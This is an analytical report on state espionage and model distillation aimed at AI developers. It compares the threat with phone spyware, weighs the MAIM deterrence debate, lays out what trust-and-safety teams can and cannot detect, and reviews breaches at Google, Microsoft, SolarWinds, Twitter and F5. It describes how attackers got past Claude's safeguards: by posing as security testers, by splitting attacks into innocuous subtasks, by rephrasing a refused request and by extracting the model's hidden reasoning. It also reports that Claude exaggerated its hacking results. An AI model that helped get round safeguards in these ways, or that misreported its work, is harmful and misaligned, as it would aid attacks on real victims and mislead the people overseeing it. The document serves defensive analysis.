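At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some of them type in contracts, source code, medical worries and drafts of things they haven't told anyone. An intelligence service that could read a large chatbot company's stored conversations would get the kind of private information that phone spyware collects, but from far more people at once.

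Compromising an AI developer would also cost much less per person than hacking phones. At $30,000 a phone, spyware for ten million people would cost $300 billion. If an intelligence service obtained the conversations of ten million users in a $10 million operation, it would pay $1 per user. It could then search those conversations for people who mention debts, affairs or a security clearance, whereas it would have to choose a target before attacking a phone.

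Limits on outgoing data would do little to stop a state from stealing officials' text. A thousand pages from each of a thousand officials is about 3 gigabytes, which could leave in under seven hours at 1 megabit per second.

A hacked phone still gives a spy more information about any one person than a chatbot company's records would. The phone provides live audio, the person's location and messages from other people, while the company has only what the user chose to type or connect, some of which the user can delete.

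### A fair comparison with phones

Phone spyware has clearly done more harm so far than theft from AI developers, which has no comparable record. In 2022 the Spanish government announced that the spyware Pegasus had infected its prime minister's phone. The Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had also infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, in the months before Saudi agents killed his associate, the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Nobody has proved that the spyware led to the killing, but a government that was prepared to kill Khashoggi could read what the two men wrote to each other.

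The largest harms from AI have been predicted, not observed. Bengio and colleagues separate risks that have already caused documented harm from others that "remain more uncertain but could be severe". Nevo is most concerned about biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would help, but anyone who stole a model could remove its safeguards.

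A state with a weapons programme has its own scientists and might gain little from such help. The greater danger may be that it loses control of what it stole. Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit, went from a surveillance company's customer to criminals within a year. Stolen model weights are just as easy to copy, and a software update cannot disable them.

The weight these forecasts deserve depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose a stolen model might contribute to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths if the chance is one in a thousand, more than anyone has traced to phone spyware, but 0.001 deaths if the chance is one in a billion.

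Even without the most extreme forecasts about AI, there are good reasons to expect a serious breach of a leading developer to do more damage than the hacking of almost any one phone. A single theft of conversations could expose more people than all known phone spyware, and a single set of stolen methods could save a rival billions of dollars in chips. A head of government's phone during a war might be an exception. The claim that such a breach would be a catastrophe does depend on the extreme forecasts, and a minor breach, such as the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum, may do less harm than the hacking of one well-chosen phone.

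### Whether some weakness keeps the peace

Some strategists think it useful that rivals can sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face preventive sabotage from its rivals. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

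*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might quickly develop weapons that overcame even nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust a promise of restraint, so they would want to stop the project before it succeeded. The paper says they could stop it because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, fragile chip supply chains and companies with lax security. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

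States have previously sabotaged technology they feared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, though North Korea still built a bomb.

Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If this is right, more secrecy isn't necessarily safer, because a state that can copy the leading model has less reason to bomb the data centre that runs it.

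In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage would deter anyone. AI improves gradually, so a rival has no clear moment to strike. The rival may not see what is happening inside a data centre, and an attack could bring retaliation that it fears more than losing the race. The United States indicated in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

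Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research would be a usable red line, since by most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that sabotage disables the project itself, so it can work even if nobody knows who did it. This answers the objection about attribution better than the one about retaliation, because a rival that intends to stay anonymous may still fear discovery.

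*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises two further problems. Sabotage would probably only slow AI down, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed enormous data centres. And if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the only threat left would be missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja would agree that this is dangerous and take it as a reason not to harden the projects, but a critic can use the same danger to argue against relying on sabotage.

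Theft also weakens the motive for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China might steal the leading model and stay competitive, and so have no decisive American advantage to fear. Aschenbrenner expects the same theft to make matters worse. He argues that a lead of one or two years would leave time for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would set off a race in which both sides skip it. The two views differ on how governments would behave when they are nearly equal in AI, and no one has experience with superintelligence that could settle the question.

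Other proposals are meant to lower the stakes without threats of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the country's AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance.

Even a supporter of MAIM has little reason to want developers' security to stay as weak as it is. Weak security also lets in criminals and small states, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would help rogue actors cause catastrophe. A rival also does not need access to the weights to threaten a data centre. A developer could keep its weights from North Korea, and its users' conversations from everyone, while its buildings remained visible and vulnerable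 to attack. Security conflicts with deterrence mainly at SL5, where a developer would try to shut out the most capable states.

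## What trust-and-safety teams can and cannot detect

Trust-and-safety teams monitor customer accounts, so they have a good chance of noticing when a state covertly uses or distills the developer's model, which usually requires an account. They have little chance of noticing anything else a state might do, such as bribing an engineer or copying the weights, because a spy can do those things without an account.

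Trust and safety developed as a profession around harms other than espionage. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) draws on workshops with 43 experts from five fields that earlier research treats as top priorities: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Espionage is not among them. The leading AI developers also employ investigators, such as Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, who specialise in hackers and propaganda.

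### How a team finds an account

Detection starts with data the company has before anyone reads a conversation: the payment card, email address and internet address behind an account, and the timing and volume of its requests. An account that sends requests day and night without a pause is probably automated. Fifty accounts that switch to a new internet address in the same minute probably have one owner.

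The company then scores the content with classifiers, which are models trained to separate requests that look like part of an attack from those that don't. A high score can get the request blocked at once or the account sent to a human investigator.

The investigator reads the flagged conversations and looks for connected accounts, which might share a payment card or paste in the same instructions. They also compare the activity with what other researchers have published about known hacking groups. If the investigator waits to ban accounts, the operation continues, but banning the first one may warn the people who run the rest.

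Once the investigators have seen enough, the company bans the accounts and uses the case to improve its classifiers. It may also warn victims, pass addresses and domain names to other companies and the authorities, and publish a report on the case. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. They belonged to hackers of every kind, not only those working for states.

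Sharing between companies works best for material that reappears unchanged. Kelley and colleagues describe a database of more than 2.3 million hashes, or digital fingerprints, of extremist material, which platforms can use to recognise an upload. A spy's request has no such fingerprint, because a legitimate security tester would also type "Find the flaws in this mail server". Companies can share the addresses a group uses, but the group can change them.

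### What never passes through an account

A trust-and-safety team that monitors customer accounts won't see a bribed engineer using a staff login or a thief using a stolen server key. Any traces they leave are in the corporate security team's records. Monitoring accounts also can't detect a state running a stolen or open-weight model on its own chips.

Misuse of stolen customer credentials falls between what teams can and cannot detect. An API key is a password that a customer's software uses to reach the model, and whoever steals one looks like that customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The activist rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. An intelligence service could do the same, probably with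 more skill.

An AI company can sometimes detect an attack on the AI industry from activity on its users' accounts. One Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI supplier's automated test system into handing over its API keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic says every attempt failed, and it could presumably follow them because the attacker was using Claude.

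OpenAI had similar luck in 2024. A suspected Chinese group known as SweetSpecter emailed malware to OpenAI's employees, posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem. The company found that the group was also using ChatGPT to help with its hacking. A more careful intelligence service would have kept its use of ChatGPT separate from its attack on OpenAI.

### State-linked users whom companies have caught

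In January 2025, eleven months after OpenAI and Microsoft announced their first cases, Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models. Iranian groups used them the most. The hackers mostly saved time on research, translation and fixing code, and Google saw no sign that Gemini had given them new abilities.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SVR hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign. The group used Claude at every stage of its spying on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product began to detect the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

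Anthropic ended the group's use of Claude, but by then the group had taken hundreds of gigabytes of data. It had also stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government body. Companies often say that they "disrupted" an operation, which does not necessarily mean that they prevented it.

Anthropic identified another Russian operation only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian activity in Africa. A user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had Claude write pro-Russian material for a local radio station, which broadcast it daily. Anthropic linked the user to an influence organisation that analysts believe the SVR took over in late 2023. Claude refused one request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, but the user rephrased the story with anonymous sources.

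A third case shows how hard it can be to tell who is behind an account. A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha used Claude to look for zero-days in security products and to study foreign governments' networks. This looks like the work of an intelligence service, but two of the group's members were undergraduates, and one was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group probed targets worldwide, but the networks its members broke into by hand were all Chinese. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation without saying the state ran it. It also warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who an attacker is, because AI gives small groups abilities that once required a large team.

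### The GTG-1002 case

The best-known case is the hacking campaign that Anthropic blames on a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The hackers got past Claude's training in two ways. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also wrote software that split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless by themselves, such as scanning one server or checking whether one password worked, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude.

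In such a case, a classifier that scores one request at a time has little evidence to use. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack, in mid-September 2025, because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations a second.

Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell whether the hackers had been using Claude for a week or for months. The bans may have come too late for some victims, because Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, who could stay in those networks without using Claude.

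Outside security researchers quickly criticised Anthropic's account. The company named no victims, did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state, and left out technical indicators, such as addresses and file signatures, that would have let other defenders search for the same group. It also had to correct its original summary, where it had claimed thousands of requests per second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the affair as an attempt to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence.

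LeCun's complaint is about motive, and Anthropic does benefit from a story in which its model is powerful and its staff are vigilant. But Anthropic also admitted that Claude had broken into real organisations and had often exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The misuse probably happened much as Anthropic describes it. The attribution to the Chinese state deserves less confidence, since nobody outside the company can check it. Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check because it publishes technical indicators for several of its cases.

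### Distillation by the million

Distillation is by far the largest abuse that AI companies have reported, measured by number of requests. OpenAI has complained about it since early 2025. Mahmood (2026) told a US House committee in April 2026 that all the major American AI companies, including Google, Anthropic and xAI, had accused Chinese firms of it.

Anthropic accused three Chinese labs in February 2026. In its September report, it described further campaigns by seven labs and gave counts for five of them.

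| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
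| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, almost 12 times the number in the February disclosure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and nobody outside Anthropic has audited the counts.

Some campaigns are easier to notice than others because each account is far more active. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through some 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. That is one every 100 seconds around the clock, and no human user behaves like that. Moonshot's ten-day operation sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day. An ordinary customer might easily send more, so investigators had to discover that the accounts belonged together to catch Moonshot.

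Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so Chinese labs generally go through resellers known as transfer stations. These resellers send their customers' requests through stolen API keys or through thousands of accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards. Some also save the conversations and sell them as training data. The Chinese AI company SenseTime used such transcripts. MiniMax, also a Chinese AI company, set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that bought transcripts are much harder to stop, because legitimate users may have produced them.

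According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work, and used the exchanges to train those models.

The labs mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the text the model produces while working through a problem. It makes better training material than the answer alone because it shows how the model reached that answer. Anthropic withholds the full text and sends back a coded reference to it, which its own systems can look up later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the tricks that worked in a larger campaign.

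Bans have slowed the copying without stopping it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Stronger safeguards worked better against Zhipu, which gave up on copying hacking skills from Claude Fable. But it then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, because its staff thought the safeguards there were weaker.

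### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic published its report, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on distillation that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports the agencies' claim that the six companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs, which they say omits the cost of the data it got by distillation.

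Anthropic's report lists five of the six companies, all except StepFun, and also lists Xiaomi and SenseTime. It refers to Z.ai by its Chinese name, Zhipu. The overlap is weaker confirmation than two independent reports would provide, because the agencies probably got some of their evidence from the developers.

The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of personal subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business would. They want developers, cloud providers and resellers to share addresses, request volumes and timing, since a campaign spread over several services may look small on each. They also suggest making the answers less useful to anyone trying to copy the model. A developer can show a suspect less of the model's reasoning, vary the style of the answers, add controlled noise to them, or secretly move the suspect to a weaker model.

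The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that if a company secretly gave suspicious accounts worse answers, ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get them too and have no way of knowing. Customers who are wrongly banned know it and can complain.

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called an earlier White House memo on distillation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and a spokesman described the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the allegations to contain Chinese AI. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

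Critics of the American position have a fair point about double standards. Distillation is a normal technique, American developers face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work, and an American company, Thinking Machines, reportedly used a Chinese model's output to help train its own. None of this contradicts the evidence of false identities and stolen cards, which would be fraud even if distillation is acceptable.

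### Awareness is not direction

The agencies' phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" could describe officials who had heard about the copying and did nothing. Even that awareness is only "likely", and the agencies would need much stronger evidence to say that an intelligence service ran the campaigns.

News reports often fail to distinguish entities based in a country from the country itself. The White House memo of April 2026 blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described this as an accusation against China. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) did the same with the advisory.

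Anthropic's report contains some evidence that the Chinese state did not closely control these operations. Moonshot forwarded to Claude the requests of a user whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with the Chinese armed forces. This user was uploading surveillance footage of one person, including video from cameras outside military sites in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded the work of engineers building a case system for a Chinese police bureau. An intelligence service in charge of these operations is unlikely to have let them send military and police data to an American company. The evidence isn't conclusive, since large governments often fail to coordinate, but it fits companies cutting corners better than it fits a state operation.

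A trust-and-safety team's success in spotting Alibaba's distillation is poor evidence that it could spot an intelligence service. Alibaba needed millions of exchanges, which made it easy to spot, and it was hard to deter because it could tolerate having its accounts banned. A spy may need only a few hundred exchanges and would care a great deal about getting caught.

### One thousand false alarms

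State users are rare, which makes them hard to find even with a good detector. Suppose that a company has one million accounts and a state runs 100 of them. The company's detector flags 90% of the state accounts and only 0.1% of the others. It produces

100 × 0.9 = 90 true alerts

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Only 90 of about 1,090 alerts, or 8%, involve a state account. At two hours per alert, one investigator would need more than a year to review them all. If the company followed the agencies' advice and secretly gave worse answers to every flagged account, more than nine in ten of the affected accounts would belong to innocent customers.

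The largest services have far more than a million users. With 100 million accounts and the same 100 spies, the detector would raise about 100,000 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in a thousand would identify a spy.

A second, independent check makes alerts much more reliable. In the example with one million accounts, suppose investigators also check each flagged account's payment and address records, and this keeps 80% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 72 state accounts and 50 innocent ones, so most of the remaining alerts are true. But the company then misses 28 state accounts instead of 10.

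Links between accounts can reduce that loss. If the 100 accounts belong to ten teams with ten accounts each, finding one may lead investigators to the other nine. This is a good reason to trace accounts to an organisation before banning them, as Anthropic tries to do with resellers. Tracing works less well against an intelligence service that gives each officer a separate identity or uses stolen keys.

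### The limits of one company's view

The 90% in this example is invented, and no company knows its real figure. A team can count the state accounts it has banned, but not the ones it missed. If the number of bans doubles, there may be twice as many spies, or the classifiers may have improved. A company can test itself by having staff pose as spies, but this shows only how well it detects methods its staff thought of. Outside tips provide another rough check, because the company can look up whether it had already flagged the accounts. The radio operation in Bangui suggests that it sometimes hasn't.

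Each company also sees only its own platform, and Anthropic says in its GTG-1002 report that it can see only how Claude is used. In its campaign to copy hacking skills, Zhipu took answers from another developer's model and used Claude mainly to grade them, so neither developer could see the whole operation from its own records. According to Fudan University, developers already share some information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such sharing doesn't help when part of the work runs on a downloaded model.

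Even on its own platform, a company may have little to review, because it has agreed by contract not to keep some business customers' conversations. Anthropic lists abuse of this arrangement among the ways state-linked researchers avoid its controls.

A company can't compel outsiders to give evidence either, such as making an email provider reveal who owns an address or a foreign reseller hand over its customer list. It can demand that its own users prove their identity, and ban those who don't. A government can often get outsiders' records with a court order, at least from companies within its reach. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, published an argument that private technical defences won't deter Chinese labs because they don't change the labs' incentives, and that only measures such as sanctions would. Alibaba's quick switch to new accounts supports this argument.

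### What the companies see and governments don't

Company teams have evidence that spy agencies mostly lack. Anthropic often sees a propaganda campaign while its operators are still planning it, whereas a social media company sees it only after publication. In one review of 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served a weapons programme. One state-funded researcher, who was redesigning a bacterial toxin and a viral protein, used Claude to write quarterly progress reports.

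An intelligence agency would normally need an agent or a wiretap to get such material. Here, the foreign researchers typed it into an American company's product themselves. But Anthropic banned that researcher for using Claude from a country where it doesn't offer the service. Its biological classifier had let most of the work through because it is designed to detect known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and it can't use a person's intentions to tell a new drug from a new poison.

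The reply is therefore a good argument for keeping these teams and giving them more resources. It doesn't show that they can protect a developer from an intelligence service, because the data they hold is about people who use the product. That data also becomes less useful as spies move to open models they can run privately.

The teams are most useful when a government tells them where to look. In the base-rate example, a tip that narrowed the search from a million accounts to 500, including all 100 of the state's accounts, would cut the expected false alerts from about 1,000 to fewer than one.

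## How large technology companies have fared against intelligence services

Google was fighting off a foreign intelligence operation six years before OpenAI was founded. Google and Microsoft have had more time and money to build their defences than any independent AI developer, so their record is the best available test of what a commercial security team can do. The comparison isn't exact, because Microsoft has more than a billion customers and some systems over 20 years old, which gives it more to defend than a younger company.

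### Google after 2009

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack on its corporate network that it traced to China. The attackers got into employees' computers through a zero-day vulnerability in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. A month later, Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that the attackers had stolen intellectual property, but not what they took or how long they had been in the network.

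Google believed that one of the intruders' main aims was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had largely failed. They got into two Gmail accounts and saw subject lines and account details, but no messages. Google also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the mail of dozens of other activists without breaching Google, probably by tricking the activists into revealing their passwords or by infecting their computers.

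The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, hit more than two dozen companies. The hackers wanted to know how companies log people in, so they looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept their cryptographic keys. This account comes from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was a US government panel of officials and outside experts.

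Google then rebuilt much of its security. It adopted "zero trust", which means a computer gets no special access just because it is on the company's network. It began recording login credentials in a database as it issued them, so a forged credential would have no matching record. It also replaced its cryptographic keys automatically where it could, and gave staff hardware login keys.

In 2018 Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees' work accounts since early 2017, when it began requiring them to log in with hardware keys. A hardware key is a small device that signs a message from a website to prove that the user has the device. The signed message includes the site's address, so a signature made for a fake login page won't work on the real one. A phishing email that lures someone to a fake page can therefore steal a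 password or a code sent by text message, but not a usable signature. Google could only count the thefts it noticed, but the result is still impressive because phishing works well even for criminal gangs.

The new defences did not stop the American and British services from tapping the links between Google's data centres. Edward Snowden's leak, not Google's monitoring, revealed the tapping to the public. Login keys also could not stop Linwei Ding, an employee who used his own account.

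### The stolen signing key

In or before 2023, hackers stole a key that let them into Microsoft's email service. Microsoft calls the hackers Storm-0558 and believes they were collecting information for the Chinese government. Google's analysts linked the group behind Aurora to at least one entity tied to Storm-0558.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, Microsoft's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service admits anyone whose token has a valid signature, so whoever holds the key can make a token for any user without knowing that user's password.

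Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing this type of key by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. Staff got no alert that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, such as Hotmail, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open organisations' mail as well. Using both the key and the flaw, Storm-0558 could get into almost any account on the service.

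The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that used a log available only to customers with a premium licence. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the next day. Microsoft assumed at first that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover that they were making tokens with Microsoft's own key.

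By then the hackers had been reading some mailboxes for about six weeks. They got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, the one from 2016 would have been useless by 2023. Other large cloud providers had protections that could have blocked or detected the forged tokens. Amazon, for example, derives signing keys that can each authorise only a specific action.

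The finding is convincing about the damage but less so about the theft, because nobody knows how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break its encryption. It suspects a connection with a 2021 break-in, in which Storm-0558 infected the laptop of an engineer at a company Microsoft was buying. Microsoft then gave the engineer access to its own network, but it has no direct evidence that the key was stolen this way. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but took six months to correct it.

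Microsoft found out about the theft only because the thief had to use the key on Microsoft's own service. This should worry AI developers, because someone who stole model weights would not have to use them on the developer's service.

### A forgotten test account

Midnight Blizzard, the SVR hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign, got into Microsoft's corporate email by guessing a password. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the hackers started in late November 2023, trying common passwords on a few accounts slowly enough to avoid triggering a block. They sent the attempts through home internet connections, so the traffic looked like that of ordinary users.

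One of the hackers' guesses worked on an old test account that required only a password. They used that account to reach an old test application that still had broad powers over Microsoft's corporate network. They then used the application to give their own applications access to employees' mailboxes.

Microsoft's security team discovered the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about six weeks after it began. A week later, Microsoft (2024) announced that the hackers had taken emails from senior executives and from security and legal staff. The hackers had first searched for what the company knew about them. Microsoft said it had no evidence that they had reached any source code.

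In a March update, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers were using information from the stolen emails to gain further access, and had reached some of its source code and internal systems. They tried up to ten times as many password guesses in February as in January. They had also taken correspondence between Microsoft and US government agencies, according to CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024).

Alex Stamos of SentinelOne, which competes with Microsoft in security, said that a second login step could have prevented the attack and that Microsoft had not enforced its own policies (IT Brew, *Microsoft’s latest compromise may have been easily avoidable*, 2024). A competitor has an incentive to say so, but Microsoft itself says that its current rules would require the second step on any such account set up today.

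Microsoft does deserve credit for detecting the hackers. Its investigators found them in the mail system's logs, partly because they knew the group's habits. Microsoft wasn't the only victim. iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft* notes that Hewlett Packard Enterprise reported a breach of its cloud email in the same month.

### Who found the SolarWinds hack

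SolarWinds never determined how the SVR got into its network. Five months into the investigation, the company's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* listed three likely routes: a zero-day in another company's product, password guessing, or deceiving an employee. The hackers had been inside for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into the company's software. Nobody noticed them until December 2020, so they went undetected for almost two years.

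SolarWinds estimates that the hackers broke into fewer than 100 of the customers who downloaded the corrupted update, less than half of Nevo's figure. SolarWinds has reason to prefer a low number, but The Washington Times (2021) reports a similar total of nine federal agencies and 100 companies.

One of those companies, the American security firm FireEye, caught the intruders after an alert in November 2020 that an employee had registered a second phone for login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that his staff followed up on the alert and learned that an intruder had registered the phone.

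More than 100 FireEye employees then worked on the case almost around the clock. After running out of other leads on how the intruder had got in, they took apart the SolarWinds software on one of their servers and found the hidden code. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect the code the next day. They also found a feature that could shut the code down and used it with help from Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy.

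Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that neither the US government's "multibillion-dollar" cybersecurity enterprise nor anyone else had detected the attack before FireEye. Mandia had already gone to the NSA in person to report the breach, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021).

FireEye detected the hackers but did not keep them out. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* reports that they were inside for months, and they stole the tools FireEye used to test its customers' security. Few companies could have done even this well, because FireEye's business was investigating break-ins and it had more than 200 intelligence analysts. Most other victims learned of the hack only when the police or a business partner told them.

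In both the State Department and FireEye cases, staff checked an alert that usually had an innocent explanation. Checking such alerts takes time that a small security team at a fast-growing company may not have.

### Employees on a foreign payroll

Saudi Arabia paid for information from inside Twitter. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, of acting as a Saudi agent and of fraud, conspiracy and obstruction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* calls it a bribe scheme. The information he passed on could help identify and locate users. Prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Mint.

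A judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the obstruction conviction. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains that he had falsified an invoice at his home in Seattle, so prosecutors should not have tried him for it in California. The ruling leaves in place the jury's finding that he was a Saudi agent, so state direction is proved on the scale used for the AI cases.

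Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer who allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia after managers questioned him and has not stood trial.

Peiter Zatko ran Twitter's security until the company fired him in January 2022. That September, he told a Senate committee that little had improved. He said that about half the staff were engineers with access to real user data, and that Twitter kept too few records to tell what they did with it. He also testified that the FBI had warned the company that at least one agent of China's Ministry of State Security was on its payroll. He said that when he told an executive he suspected another foreign agent, the executive replied that since Twitter already had one, it hardly mattered if there were more.

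Twitter said Zatko's allegations were full of inaccuracies. He testified under oath, but he was a dismissed employee in a dispute with the company, and no court has tested the claim about China. The Abouammo conviction still makes Zatko's general complaint more believable, because Abouammo, a partnerships manager, had access to users' private details that he should hardly have needed.

### A breach in 2025

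F5 sells equipment that manages and protects network traffic for many large companies and governments. In October 2025 it disclosed that hackers working for a state it did not name had maintained long-term access to the systems where it develops its main product. They took some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed, though F5 said it knew of none that were critical. It had discovered the intrusion in August, and the Justice Department allowed it to delay the announcement.

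F5's stolen source code is equivalent to an AI developer's algorithmic insights. Knowing about unfixed flaws also helps an intelligence service, because each one is a potential zero-day that the service didn't have to find itself.

### Trading firms as a counterexample

Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms as companies that keep their secrets, but he bases this on conversations and offers no data on how often such secrets leak. They apparently do leak sometimes. In April 2024 Jane Street, the firm he names, sued two former traders and their new employer, alleging that they had taken a very profitable options strategy. The parties settled that December.

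Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at an AI developer need to know how a particular breakthrough works, so the company could vet them and keep the details from everyone else. The example of trading firms suggests that a business can work this way and make a lot of money, at least when its main opponents are competitors.

### How much was skill and how much neglect

The table sorts the six breaches by what made them possible. The last two columns are judgements.

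| Breach | Way in | Rare ability | Ordinary neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Browser zero-day | Some, though a rich gang could get a zero-day too | None shown |
| Twitter, 2014–15 | Payment to an employee | Little | Wide access to user data |
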